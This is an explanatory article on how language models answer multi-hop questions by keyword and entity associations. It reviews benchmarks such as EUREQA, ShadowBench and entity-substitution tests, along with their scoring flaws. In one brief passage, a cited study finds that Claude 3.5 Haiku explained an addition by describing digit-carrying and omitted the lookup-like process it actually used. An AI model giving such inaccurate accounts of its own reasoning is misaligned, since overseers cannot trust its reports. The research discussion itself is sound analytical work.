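# Keyword and entity shortcuts in the reasoning of large language models

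## Answering by association and answering by reasoning

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a given text continues. It can answer a question correctly by working through the steps the question calls for, or by giving an answer that often appeared near a name or keyword from the question in the training text. Researchers call the second way a shortcut, and they have tried to find out how often models use shortcuts, how to detect them, and when they lead to wrong answers.

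*Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) begins by asking who produced "Gardener of Eden" and also acted in "J. Edgar". Answering it requires finding whoever is both a producer of the first film and a cast member of the second. "Gardener of Eden" had three producers, Allen Bain, Leonardo DiCaprio and Brad Simpson, and of these only DiCaprio is in the cast of "J. Edgar", where he plays the title role.

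A March 2023 version of ChatGPT correctly named DiCaprio. It could have done this without comparing any lists, because both titles presumably appear with his name in a lot of text. When Li and colleagues gave the model only the keywords "Gardener of Eden", "J. Edgar" and "actor", without the question, it almost always answered DiCaprio. So the keywords are enough to produce the answer, but this does not prove that the model relied on them when it had the full question.

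Li and colleagues then replaced the title "J. Edgar" with a chain of descriptions from which the model had to work out the film. The model now answered "Adam Sandler", who neither produced nor acted in either film. They suspect that the model associated "Eden" with "Adam". The writer and the main character of "Gardener of Eden" are both called Adam, and the model nearly always named Sandler when they asked it for actors of that name. This guess is plausible, but it concerns only one case, and a model might fail the longer question simply because it is harder. EUREQA, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from such replacements, tests the guess more broadly.

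### The terms

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Eden" may be one token and "Schmeichel" several, depending on the model. An entity is a specific named thing, such as a person, film, company or place. "J. Edgar" is an entity, while "actor" is only a keyword. An association is a learned tendency for one word or entity to make another more likely in the model's output. For example, "Eden" may make "Adam" more likely.

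A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store facts as well as associations. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can produce from its weights without finding them in the user's prompt. For example, a model uses parametric knowledge when it completes "The year Scarlett Johansson was born in is" with "1984" and has no document to consult.

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts through intermediate entities. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The paper writes the two facts as r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, so the answer to the whole question is r₂(r₁(e₁)). In this example, e₁ is Johansson, e₂ is 1984 and e₃ is the United States. The year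 1984 is the bridge entity, the unnamed entity that links the two facts. "J. Edgar" also became a bridge entity when Li and colleagues replaced its title with a description.

The intended reasoning path is the sequence of steps that the question's wording requires and that justifies the correct answer. A shortcut uses an association to reach an answer and skips a step or condition the question requires.

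A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, for example "Johansson was born in 1984, Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, so the answer is the United States". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives reasons to be cautious about treating such text as a record of how the model reached its answer. It cites an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found components that perform addition alongside others that work like a lookup table, pairing something near 36 with something near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying digits and left out the lookup. It gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation was not strictly a chain of thought. But the paper also cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that models wrote nonsensical leaps in the middle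 of hard competition problems and still reached the correct solution.

A hallucination is fluent output that is false, unsupported, or in conflict with the prompt. The output "Adam Sandler" is an example. A model can also hallucinate without taking a shortcut, by inventing an answer when it has no relevant fact.

### Four cases that accuracy cannot separate

A model that answers "the United States" to the Johansson question may have recalled 1984 and then the Los Angeles Games, which is a right answer by reasoning. Or it may have gone straight from an American actress to her country, which is a right answer by shortcut. If the question is about Emma Stone instead, the same shortcut leads to a wrong answer, because Stone is also American but was born in 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games. A model that never learned Stone's year of birth may guess a country, and if it guesses incorrectly, that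 is a wrong answer from missing knowledge.

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a reference answer, so the correct response to the Johansson question counts however the model reached it. If a test contains mostly people like Johansson, a model that has only the association will score as well as one that combines the facts. A wrong answer doesn't show how the model reached it either. In the error about Stone, the model may have lacked her year of birth, or it may have had the year and not used it. Supplying the year would help only in the first case.

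Accuracy scores can hide how models reached their answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers to science problems that models had reached by numerical search, enumeration, guessing or working back from a candidate answer, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. They judged that such answers made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of those credited as correct, depending on the frontier model. Removing them can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 on plain accuracy, 48.1% to 46.9%, but trails it 38.0% to 41.7% when only properly derived answers count.

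These figures come from an automatic judge with limited accuracy. On 300 solutions labeled by PhD-level experts, its labels matched theirs 75.4% of the time, and it detected only 61.2% of the shortcuts they had identified. The published rates also imply that the experts had passed about a third of the solutions it flagged. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ. The study does show that scoring only the final answer gives full credit to methods the experts rejected, but it does not examine entity cues.

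One of its examples is debatable. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, a little over 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem was meant to test. A mathematician might reply that the match proves the answer correct, because a number has only one prime factorization. Whether a method is a shortcut depends on what the question is meant to require, and people will disagree about that for some questions.

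### When an association becomes a fault

Associations are often good evidence. Text about special relativity usually does concern Einstein, and someone who half remembers a physics lecture would guess his name too. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same point about images in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a program that has learned to detect grass will be right about most photographs of cows but fail on a cow at the beach. They note that many opportunities for shortcuts come from natural relationships like this, and that larger datasets do not remove them.

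Answering by association goes wrong when a condition in the prompt overrules the association. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a prompt that offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. A model that answers "Einstein" has followed an association that works in most texts and ignored the word "not", which rules him out. Similarly, walking a short distance is usually sensible, but not when the errand is to get a car washed, because the car has to be there.

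### Shortcuts before large language models

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left and moons are always in the other two corners. It scores well on new pictures with the same layout but falls to random guessing when the positions change, because it learned location instead of shape. Test data from the same source as the training data contain the same regularities, so researchers cannot tell from a high score which rule the network uses.

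In question answering, much of the early evidence came from HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote each question to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. In the usual setting, a system receives the two paragraphs it should need and eight distractors. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, built on the language model BERT, that scores each paragraph separately and so cannot combine information from two of them. It reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, out of 100) of 67.08, while the best competing system listed in the paper scored 69.76.

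People could skip a hop as well. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two paragraphs each question was based on. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, so a reader can find "pygmy chimpanzee" without learning which animal the reserve protects. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 needed more than one hop. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo case, and 26 contained redundant conditions that a reader could ignore.

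Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found the same weakness in 26 of 50 sampled questions, then tested whether a model exploited it. One question asks what the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the football statistics body IFFHS in 1992. A system should first identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, but it can also find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" to the one sentence that contains them. Jiang and Bansal added a decoy document about someone else with the answer "World's Best Defender". The correct answer stays the same, but the keywords now match two passages. Across the dataset, such decoys cut the share of exactly correct answers from 42.32% to 26.67%. In 96.3% of the new failures, the model had picked text from a decoy, which is stronger evidence of the shortcut than the drop in accuracy alone.

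To prevent such shortcuts, *MuSiQue* (2021) composes its questions from single-hop ones, so that the answer to one becomes part of the next, and selects combinations that require the connection. This addresses shortcuts in the supplied paragraphs, but a large language model answering from memory can use associations it learned in training, which dataset builders cannot easily see. Yang and colleagues judged 85% of the questions in one earlier multi-hop dataset to be prone to shortcuts.

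### How researchers look for a shortcut

The simplest test for a shortcut is to remove the suspected cue. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines reasoning as a shortcut if the answer passes when there is a hint in the prompt or a loophole in the checking program, but fails once the hint or loophole is removed. This works well for a planted hint that has nothing to do with the task. But a film title also carries information. Replacing it with a description adds a step, and a fall in accuracy may be partly due to that step.

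Replacing the cue with another entity of the same kind, and changing nothing else, keeps the difficulty closer to constant. If a passage states where a person works, the model should give that workplace when asked, whoever the person is. Entity bias is a change in the model's answer caused by the entity named in the prompt, when the task gives no reason for the change. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the fact under test.

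Researchers can also set the cue against the correct answer, as Jiang and Bansal did with their decoys. The association and the intended path then lead to different answers, so the particular mistake a model makes can show whether it followed the association. Hu and colleagues add separate questions about the facts involved, which help distinguish a shortcut from missing knowledge. Another precaution is measuring selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses an action when a constraint requires it than when the constraint is absent. Without that comparison, a model that always picks the unusual option would seem to have understood every constraint.

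Other researchers count how often the cue and the answer occur together in training data. Developers rarely release those data, so Yang and colleagues searched a substitute collection of about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose head entity (Johansson, in the example) and answer never appeared in the same document. When the best models knew both single facts, they combined them without writing out the steps about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. So the models can answer at least some types of question without this kind of shortcut.

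Tracing means searching a model's internal states for the missing step. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes work with Patchscopes, a method for turning those states into readable text. The researchers found a representation of the bridge entity when the model actually combined two facts, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. Finding a bridge entity such as "1984" would still not prove that the answer depended on it.

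To establish that a model depends on a shortcut, researchers have to alter its internal state or its training and see whether its answers change. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), which lists correlations between keywords and answers among its targets, identifies training examples that encourage shortcuts and adjusts what the model learns from them. In 2019, Jiang and Bansal took a simpler approach and added decoys to the training data, which raised exact matches on the decoy test from 26.67% to 37.65%. Such gains do not necessarily show that a model has learned to reason across paragraphs. When Min and colleagues retrained their single-paragraph system on distractors chosen to fool it, its score on those distractors recovered from 46.84 to 60.10, although it still could not combine two paragraphs.

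## Tests that replace names with descriptions

The EUREQA benchmark of Li and colleagues has 2,991 questions in which descriptions replace most of the names that would help a model find the answer. A model that depends on associations between names should fail more often without those names. Li and colleagues posted a first version in November 2023 and published the final one in June 2024.

### How EUREQA builds a question

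A EUREQA question is a chain of one to five layers. Each layer has an entity, a fact about that entity, and a relation that connects it to the entity in the next layer. Li and colleagues write these as eᵢ, fᵢ and rᵢ. A five-layer question involves six entities. It names e₆ and hides the other five, and the answer is e₁. A solver works back from e₆. The entity e₅ is the one that has the relation r₅ to e₆ and fits the fact f₅. The same method then gives e₄, and so on down to e₁.

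The chains come from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues used a snapshot from September 2021 so that the models' training data would have included the same information. A program starts from a seed entity, taken from ChatGPT or the website of the polling company YouGov, and takes a random walk through the database. At each step, it randomly picks a relation, a fact and a next entity. It stops when it has five layers or finds no valid way to continue.

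A relation is valid only if it links the entity to more than one other entity. For Tiger Woods, "award" is valid because he has won several, but "college" is not because DBpedia lists only one. A fact is easy if it fits only one entity in the database and hard if it fits several. For example, "his father is Sean Connery" is easy because it fits only Jason Connery, while "its parent company is Comcast" is hard because it fits Xfinity as well as NBCUniversal.

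ChatGPT turned the database entries into sentences, and placeholders then replaced the hidden names. Each placeholder consists of a category and a letter, as in "Actor C stars in TV Series D". The last sentence of a question gives the only real name in the chain, for example "Film F is You So Crazy."

Two filters removed unsuitable chains. The uniqueness filter searched DBpedia for every entity that met both conditions of a layer, and kept the chain only if each layer had exactly one solution. For the knowledge filter, Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT three times whether each statement behind a layer was correct, and took the majority answer. This check is weak because ChatGPT saw both names in the statement and only had to say yes, while a solver has one name and must recall the other. Li and colleagues don't report testing ChatGPT on false statements, which would show whether it said yes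 too readily.

The final set has 428 five-layer questions with easy facts and 1,363 with hard facts. Li and colleagues took 300 of the hard questions and removed layers one at a time, which gave 300 questions at each depth from four layers to one.

### One chain from end to start

In one five-layer question, the last sentence identifies Person F as the actor Xander Berkeley. The table shows how a solver gets from him to Person A, using the answer from each row to solve the next.

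| Hidden entity | Relation to the entity already known | Fact | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film E | Xander Berkeley stars in it | Craig Safan composed its music | *Tag: The Assassination Game* |
| Person D | stars in *Tag* | is married to Linda Hamilton | Bruce Abbott |
| Person C | is married to Bruce Abbott | stars in *Curvature* | Linda Hamilton |
| Film B | Linda Hamilton stars in it | StudioCanal produced it | *Terminator 2* |
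| Person A | directed *Terminator 2* | is an author of *The Art of Avatar* | James Cameron |

Each step finds the entries that two lists share. For Person D, the cast of *Tag* includes Perry Lang, Linda Hamilton, John Mengatti and Bruce Abbott. DBpedia lists two husbands for Hamilton, Cameron and Abbott, and only Abbott is also in the cast.

A solver can also answer the question without following the whole chain. Linda Hamilton is the hidden Person C, but the text also names her as the wife of Person D. A reader who sees that Person D is married to both Person C and Linda Hamilton can guess that they are the same woman without identifying Film E or Bruce Abbott. The relation in the last step passes the validity rule because Cameron has directed many films, but *Terminator 2* has only one director, so a solver who knows the film doesn't need the book. Someone might even start with *The Art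 of Avatar*, for which DBpedia lists three authors, and guess Cameron immediately.

Li and colleagues print one other five-layer question in full, a longer form of the DiCaprio example, and it has the same flaw. Its hidden Company C is Malpaso Productions, which the text mentions in another layer. Two questions are too few to show how common such repeats are in the whole set, but they show that a five-layer question may need far fewer than five steps.

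### Scores at each depth

Li and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They posed each question both alone and after two worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All of these models are now several generations old.

| Model and prompt | 1 layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5, easy facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, question alone | 22.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
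| ChatGPT, with examples | 53.3 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 47.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, question alone | 45.0 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 17.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemini-Pro, with examples | 49.3 | 23.5 | 28.6 | 24.3 | 21.5 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4, question alone | 60.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 46.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 76.0 | 63.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 81.8 |

Two doctoral students in computer science answered 50 of the hard five-layer questions and averaged 95%, which shows that a careful person can answer them. The students could search DBpedia while the models worked from memory, so comparing their scores is not fair. But memory probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since GPT-4 scored 62.0% in a separate test that put the relevant database entries into its prompt.

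GPT-4 gained about 20 points when the facts were easy, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it is good at finding shortcuts. A more ordinary explanation is that the first-layer fact in the easy set fits only one entity, so a solver who knows that fact can ignore the other four layers and still give a fully justified answer. Min and colleagues found redundant conditions of this kind in HotpotQA.

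### Why five layers were hardly harder than two

If GPT-4 solved each layer 76% of the time, its score on one-layer questions, and its errors were independent, it would solve all five layers with probability 0.76⁵, or about 25%. It scored 61.9%. The same calculation gives about 4% for ChatGPT, which scored 39.0%. With examples, both models lost more than ten points between one layer and two, and almost nothing after that. *Deceiving Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the 2023 version, used a different set of 1,600 questions. It reports that GPT-4 without examples scored 62.7% on two layers and 68.1% on five, although extra layers could not make a question easier if a model had to solve every layer.

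The assumption that errors are independent may be wrong, because a model may know everything about the films and actors in some chains and very little about those in others. A model that solved every layer in 62% of the chains and 37% of the layers in the rest would have an expected accuracy of 76%, 67%, 64%, 63% and 62% at one to five layers, which is close to GPT-4's scores. So a model could produce this pattern while working through each chain, but it would have to make no mistakes on most of them.

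A shortcut could also produce this pattern, in which accuracy drops at the second layer and then stays about the same. A one-layer question about James Cameron would mention both *The Art of Avatar* and *Terminator 2*. The second layer replaces *Terminator 2* with a description, and the third, fourth and fifth layers change only the distant parts of the chain. *The Art of Avatar* remains in the text throughout, so a model that guesses from the book title should get worse only at the second layer. Here the shortcut raises the model's score, because associating Avatar with Cameron leads to the right answer. Accuracy on EUREQA can therefore understate how often models skip steps.

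Li and colleagues' scoring rule adds to the uncertainty because it counts a response as correct if the name of the right answer appears anywhere in it. A model that writes out its reasoning often lists candidates. If it wrote that James Cameron, Jon Landau and Peter Jackson wrote *The Art of Avatar*, and then wrongly chose Jackson, the response would still count as correct. The worked examples in the prompt list candidates in this way, which could encourage models to do the same. Li and colleagues do not report how many responses counted as correct ended on a different name, so the size of this effect is unknown.

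Scoring each hidden entity separately would help distinguish these explanations. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vector Policy Optimization* while testing a training method. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name all five hidden entities with its extended reasoning switched off, and scored it on the share it named exactly, taking the best of three attempts at each question. On 682 hard questions, it scored 8.1% before training on EUREQA and 20.6% to 21.6% afterwards, depending on the training method. But they report only the average over the five entities. A model that always got only the final answer right would score 20%, so these figures cannot show whether Qwen3-8B followed the chains.

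There is little other evidence on newer models. The benchmark's project page, *Are LLMs following the correct reasoning paths?*, has only the 2024 results. Qwen3-8B's scores are not comparable with GPT-4's, because Qwen3-8B is a much smaller model and was scored much more strictly. Its scores also don't show how a current frontier model would do.

### Twenty wrong answers

Li and colleagues looked at 20 questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly despite the worked examples. In 80% of them, the model chose a plausible but wrong entity partway through the chain, which made the final answer wrong. In one case it took "founder of a rocket company" to mean Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, instead of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Blue Origin. Li and colleagues say this proves their claim that models rely on semantic cues.

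The Musk error does look like the result of an association, since many more texts about rocket companies must mention Musk than Bezos. But the 80% count is weak evidence for associations, because a model that writes out a chain of steps and ends on the wrong name has nearly always made a wrong step somewhere. The count only shows where the errors arose. Li and colleagues did not count how often the wrong entity was more strongly associated with the wording than the right one, as Musk is with rockets, which would be more informative.

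The sample may also be older than the results around it. The 2023 draft by Li and colleagues contains almost the same passage word for word, including the percentage and the example, but they later replaced the questions, and GPT-4's five-layer score fell from 77.8% to 61.9%.

### Does similarity reveal a shortcut?

The main evidence for shortcuts in EUREQA is an analysis of similarity. Li and colleagues used a separate language model that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts get similar vectors. They compared the vector of the correct answer with the vector of every other Wikipedia entity in the question. If a is the answer, M is the set of the other entities and v(x) is the vector of x, the score of a question is

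s = (1/|M|) · Σ v(a)·v(m), summed over every m in M.

A high score means that the names in the question are, on average, close to the answer. Li and colleagues then computed GPT-4's accuracy on questions with scores from 0.00 to 0.10, from 0.01 to 0.11, and so on. They reasoned that a model that follows the chain should be equally accurate at every score, while a model that uses associations should be more accurate at higher scores.

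On the hard questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose with similarity. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy varied little with depth among questions with the same similarity score, especially when that score was below 0.25. They conclude that GPT-4 takes shortcuts.

The first finding would support this conclusion if the questions differed only in similarity, but they probably differ in other ways too. James Cameron, *Terminator 2* and *Avatar* appear together in many texts, so a model trained on those texts is likely both to associate the names and to know who directed the films. It would do better on this question than on one about an obscure composer even if it worked through every layer of both questions. Higher accuracy on high-similarity questions could therefore come from knowing the facts better rather than from associating the names. The similarity score is also calculated from the names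 alone, using a different model, so it measures GPT-4's associations only indirectly.

Accuracy at equal similarity is more informative, because a five-layer question has more steps that can go wrong than a one-layer question. But the comparison is imperfect. Names deep in the chain usually have little to do with the answer, so longer questions tend to have lower average similarity. A five-layer question with the same average as a one-layer question is therefore likely to be unusual. It may involve closely connected famous people and films, which would make it easier than most five-layer questions.

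On the easy questions the trend reversed, and GPT-4 did better when similarity was below 0.25 than when it was higher. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relied on one or two obvious entities and stopped before it considered those closest to the answer. That could be true, but if accuracy rising with similarity on the hard set and falling with it on the easy set both count as signs of shortcuts, it is hard to say what result would have been evidence against them.

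A better test would first measure whether the model can recall each fact separately, then compare questions whose facts it recalls equally well. If similarity still predicted accuracy, familiarity would be a less likely explanation. EUREQA's knowledge filter can't provide this measurement because it records only a yes answer from ChatGPT.

### ShadowBench restores the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), a newer benchmark, adds a control that EUREQA lacks by asking the same questions with and without the person's name. Each question describes someone by one trait and asks which of four options describes the same person by another. For example, a question may say that "the subject" founded Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct option may describe the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The model is intended to identify Jeff Bezos from the first trait and then recognize him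 in the second. In the control condition, the question includes his name, so the model only has to find the option that fits him. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures the effect of removing the name.

The people come from technology, tennis and acting. Maharjan and Liu ranked them within each field by a popularity score based 50% on Wikipedia page views, 30% on the number of references in the article and 20% on its length. They used the top tenth and the bottom tenth, leaving out people with articles of fewer than 15 sentences. The facts come from Wikipedia as it stood on January 1, 2023. Human reviewers checked that each description pointed to only one person. In a sample of ten articles, about 2% of the original sentences passed all the checks. Each pair of remaining facts about a person was turned into two questions, one in each direction. The benchmark has 7,074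 questions about 481 people.

With four answer options, a model has many ways to choose correctly without identifying anyone, so Maharjan and Liu revised the benchmark twice to block some of them. The first version removed only names, so a model could match "she" in the question to the only woman among the options. The second version replaced pronouns with "the subject". It also took the wrong options from people within 25 years of the right one, because models had been ruling out candidates from the wrong era. Some words still revealed gender, such as "Best Actress" or "WTA" (the women's tennis association), so in the third version all four options describe people of the same gender.

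These changes lowered Qwen3-8B's scores, most of all on questions about famous actors, where its accuracy with written reasoning fell from 57% to 48% and then 44%. On the same questions, the older open model Llama-3-8B improved from 36% to 52% after the first revision and stayed there. Maharjan and Liu tested the earlier versions only on these two small models, so it is unknown how much the cues would have helped GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also acknowledge that frontier models sometimes still use hints about the era.

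### Famous and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April and May 2026. Both models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer. The table shows their accuracy in percent with and without the name in the question.

| People | GPT-5.4, with name | Without | Drop | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with name | Without | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
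| Technology, famous | 97.59 | 92.48 | 5.11 | 98.76 | 96.13 | 2.63 |
| Technology, obscure | 89.06 | 76.63 | 12.43 | 91.59 | 80.65 | 10.94 |
| Tennis, famous | 93.39 | 87.28 | 6.11 | 93.39 | 88.06 | 5.33 |
| Tennis, obscure | 85.08 | 77.96 | 7.12 | 84.78 | 79.05 | 5.73 |
| Actors, famous | 96.82 | 95.36 | 1.46 | 99.14 | 98.54 | 0.60 |
| Actors, obscure | 77.56 | 56.93 | 20.63 | 78.42 | 61.69 | 16.73 |

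In *ShadowBench*, only GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, lost over 20% without the name, and only on obscure actors. Claude's largest drop was 16.73 points, though the abstract names both GPT-5.4 and Claude when it mentions drops of over 20%. For famous people, both models did almost as well without the name, and Claude lost less than a point on actors. The results show that the models often fail to connect one description of an obscure person to another. They do not support the stronger claim that models in general need a name to recall what they know.

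Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, which makes the drops look smaller than they are. If GPT-5.4 guessed at random whenever it could not identify the right answer, its scores on obscure actors imply that it could identify the answer to about 70% of the questions with the name and about 43% without it.

The obscure groups contain 397 people and the famous groups 84, so questions about obscure people have a larger pool of wrong options. To check whether this made them harder, Maharjan and Liu used equal numbers of people from each group. When the questions left out names, GPT-5.4 still scored 96.51% on famous actors and 56.97% on obscure ones, so the size of the pool does not explain the difference.

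A correct answer doesn't prove that the model identified the person. In another experiment, Maharjan and Liu gave Qwen3-8B further training meant to make it forget particular people. Afterward, it never wrote the obscure people's names in its reasoning, but still chose the right option for them 60% to 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that it had linked the two descriptions directly. Skipping the bridge entity this way is the kind of shortcut the benchmark should exclude. The model may instead have used the name internally without writing it.

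### A lost cue or a misleading one

Removing a name can cause a model to make errors in two ways. The name may have been a retrieval cue that made related facts more likely in the model's output, so without it the model fails to produce facts it otherwise could. Or the remaining words may be associated with a different entity, which may lead the model to a wrong answer. "Adam Sandler" would be an error of the second kind if Li and colleagues are right about "Eden".

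Maharjan and Liu found some evidence that names help recall. They took 50 questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and asked them again, with an instruction not to mention the subject's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Part of that fall may have other causes, since a model that answers with some randomness will get a few questions wrong on a second try, and an instruction to avoid any word may be distracting. Repeating the questions without the instruction, and again with a ban on an unrelated word, would have shown how much these matter.

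When EUREQA replaces *Terminator 2* with a description, the question loses a name closely tied to Cameron and gains others, including StudioCanal and *Curvature*. A fall in accuracy could come from the missing name, the added names or the extra reasoning step. Adding the new names while keeping *Terminator 2* would test whether the new names mislead the model.

ShadowBench leaves the other words in place when it removes the name, but accuracy alone still doesn't show why a model failed. Suppose one of the wrong options in the Blue Origin question described the chief executive of Tesla. A model that had failed to recall Bezos would spread its errors over the three wrong options, while one that associated rocket companies with Musk would choose the Tesla option much more often than the other two. Maharjan and Liu report the models' accuracy, but not which wrong options they chose.

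## Tests that swap the entities in a text

EUREQA and ShadowBench require models to answer from memory, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model never learned the fact. Substitution tests put the facts in the prompt instead. Researchers take a passage and a question about it, change the names or numbers, and keep the steps that lead to the answer. A model that works only from the passage should do equally well on both versions. If it does worse on the changed version, the original names or numbers may have been helping it.

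A drop in accuracy after a swap can mean different things depending on the replacement. Suppose a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. If "Taiwan" replaces "Germany", the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model may still answer "Germany". If invented names replace both countries, the passage no longer conflicts with what the model learned, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that familiar names had made the original passage easier.

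### Passages that contradict memory

The Taiwan example comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). Each test starts with a question, its answer, and a passage that contains the answer. A program replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity, which becomes the new correct answer. In the main test, the replacement is the answer to another question in the same dataset and has the same type as the original answer (for example, both are people, dates or places).

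Longpre and colleagues trained T5, an early language model, to answer questions from a dataset called Natural Questions. They then tested it on changed passages, counting only questions that it had answered correctly with the original passage. If pₒ is the share of its answers that match the original answer and pₛ is the share that match the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

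For example, a model that gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/70, or about 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, so it does not measure how often the swap caused an error.

T5 rarely gave the substitute in more than half of cases, and it gave the original answer in up to 20%. A version trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, gave the original answer in up to 75%. Most of these original answers came on questions like those in training. For the model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. So the test mainly detected answers that T5 had learned while training for this task, rather than its general knowledge of the world.

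The ratio also depended on the model's size and training. On familiar questions, it rose from under 15% in a 60-million-parameter version of T5 to at least 50% in an 11-billion-parameter version. It was also higher when the passages in the training data were less likely to contain the answer, presumably because the model often had to answer without them during training. When Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Reliance on memory was therefore partly a result of training, and a larger model trained differently would not necessarily show it.

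Longpre and colleagues also read 40 of the answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute. In 47.5% of them, T5 had invented an answer that was not in the passage. For example, one changed passage said "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and T5 answered "the oiled bird". Another 20% were forms of the original or substitute answer that the strict scoring had not counted as matches, and 12.5% were different correct answers.

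Swaps could disrupt T5's answers even without introducing a contradiction. When the program replaced a name with another name for the same entity, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", T5 still gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. The swaps also made some passages harder for people. In samples that Longpre and colleagues graded by hand, the reader found the expected answer in 82% of the passages with a substitute from the dataset and 91% of the originals.

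When given several passages, models can make the opposite mistake and rely too much on the text. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a 2022 study in which Chen and colleagues altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the changes and still answered with an entity from the passages. An answer taken from the text therefore doesn't prove that the model understood it.

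### Names as an index to memory

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A model should judge only whether the conclusion follows from the premise, but it may answer yes because it has memorized the conclusion as a fact.

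To test this, McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. They call a conclusion attested if the answer indicates that the model's training text supports it. They then replaced the premise with a random statement about the same entities, as in the Bush example, so that the conclusion should no longer follow. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer that the conclusion followed when it was attested as when it was not. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the conclusion. These cases could explain the difference only if they were much more common among attested conclusions.

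The experiment shows that memory of a conclusion influences the model's judgment, but not that names trigger the memory. To test whether they do, McKenna and colleagues changed the names and kept the rest of both statements. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds when "location X" replaces "India" and "food Y" replaces "rice". They also used real names that were rare in news text, as in "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies", and real names that were common, as in "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". The table shows recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model recognized.

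| Names in both statements | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

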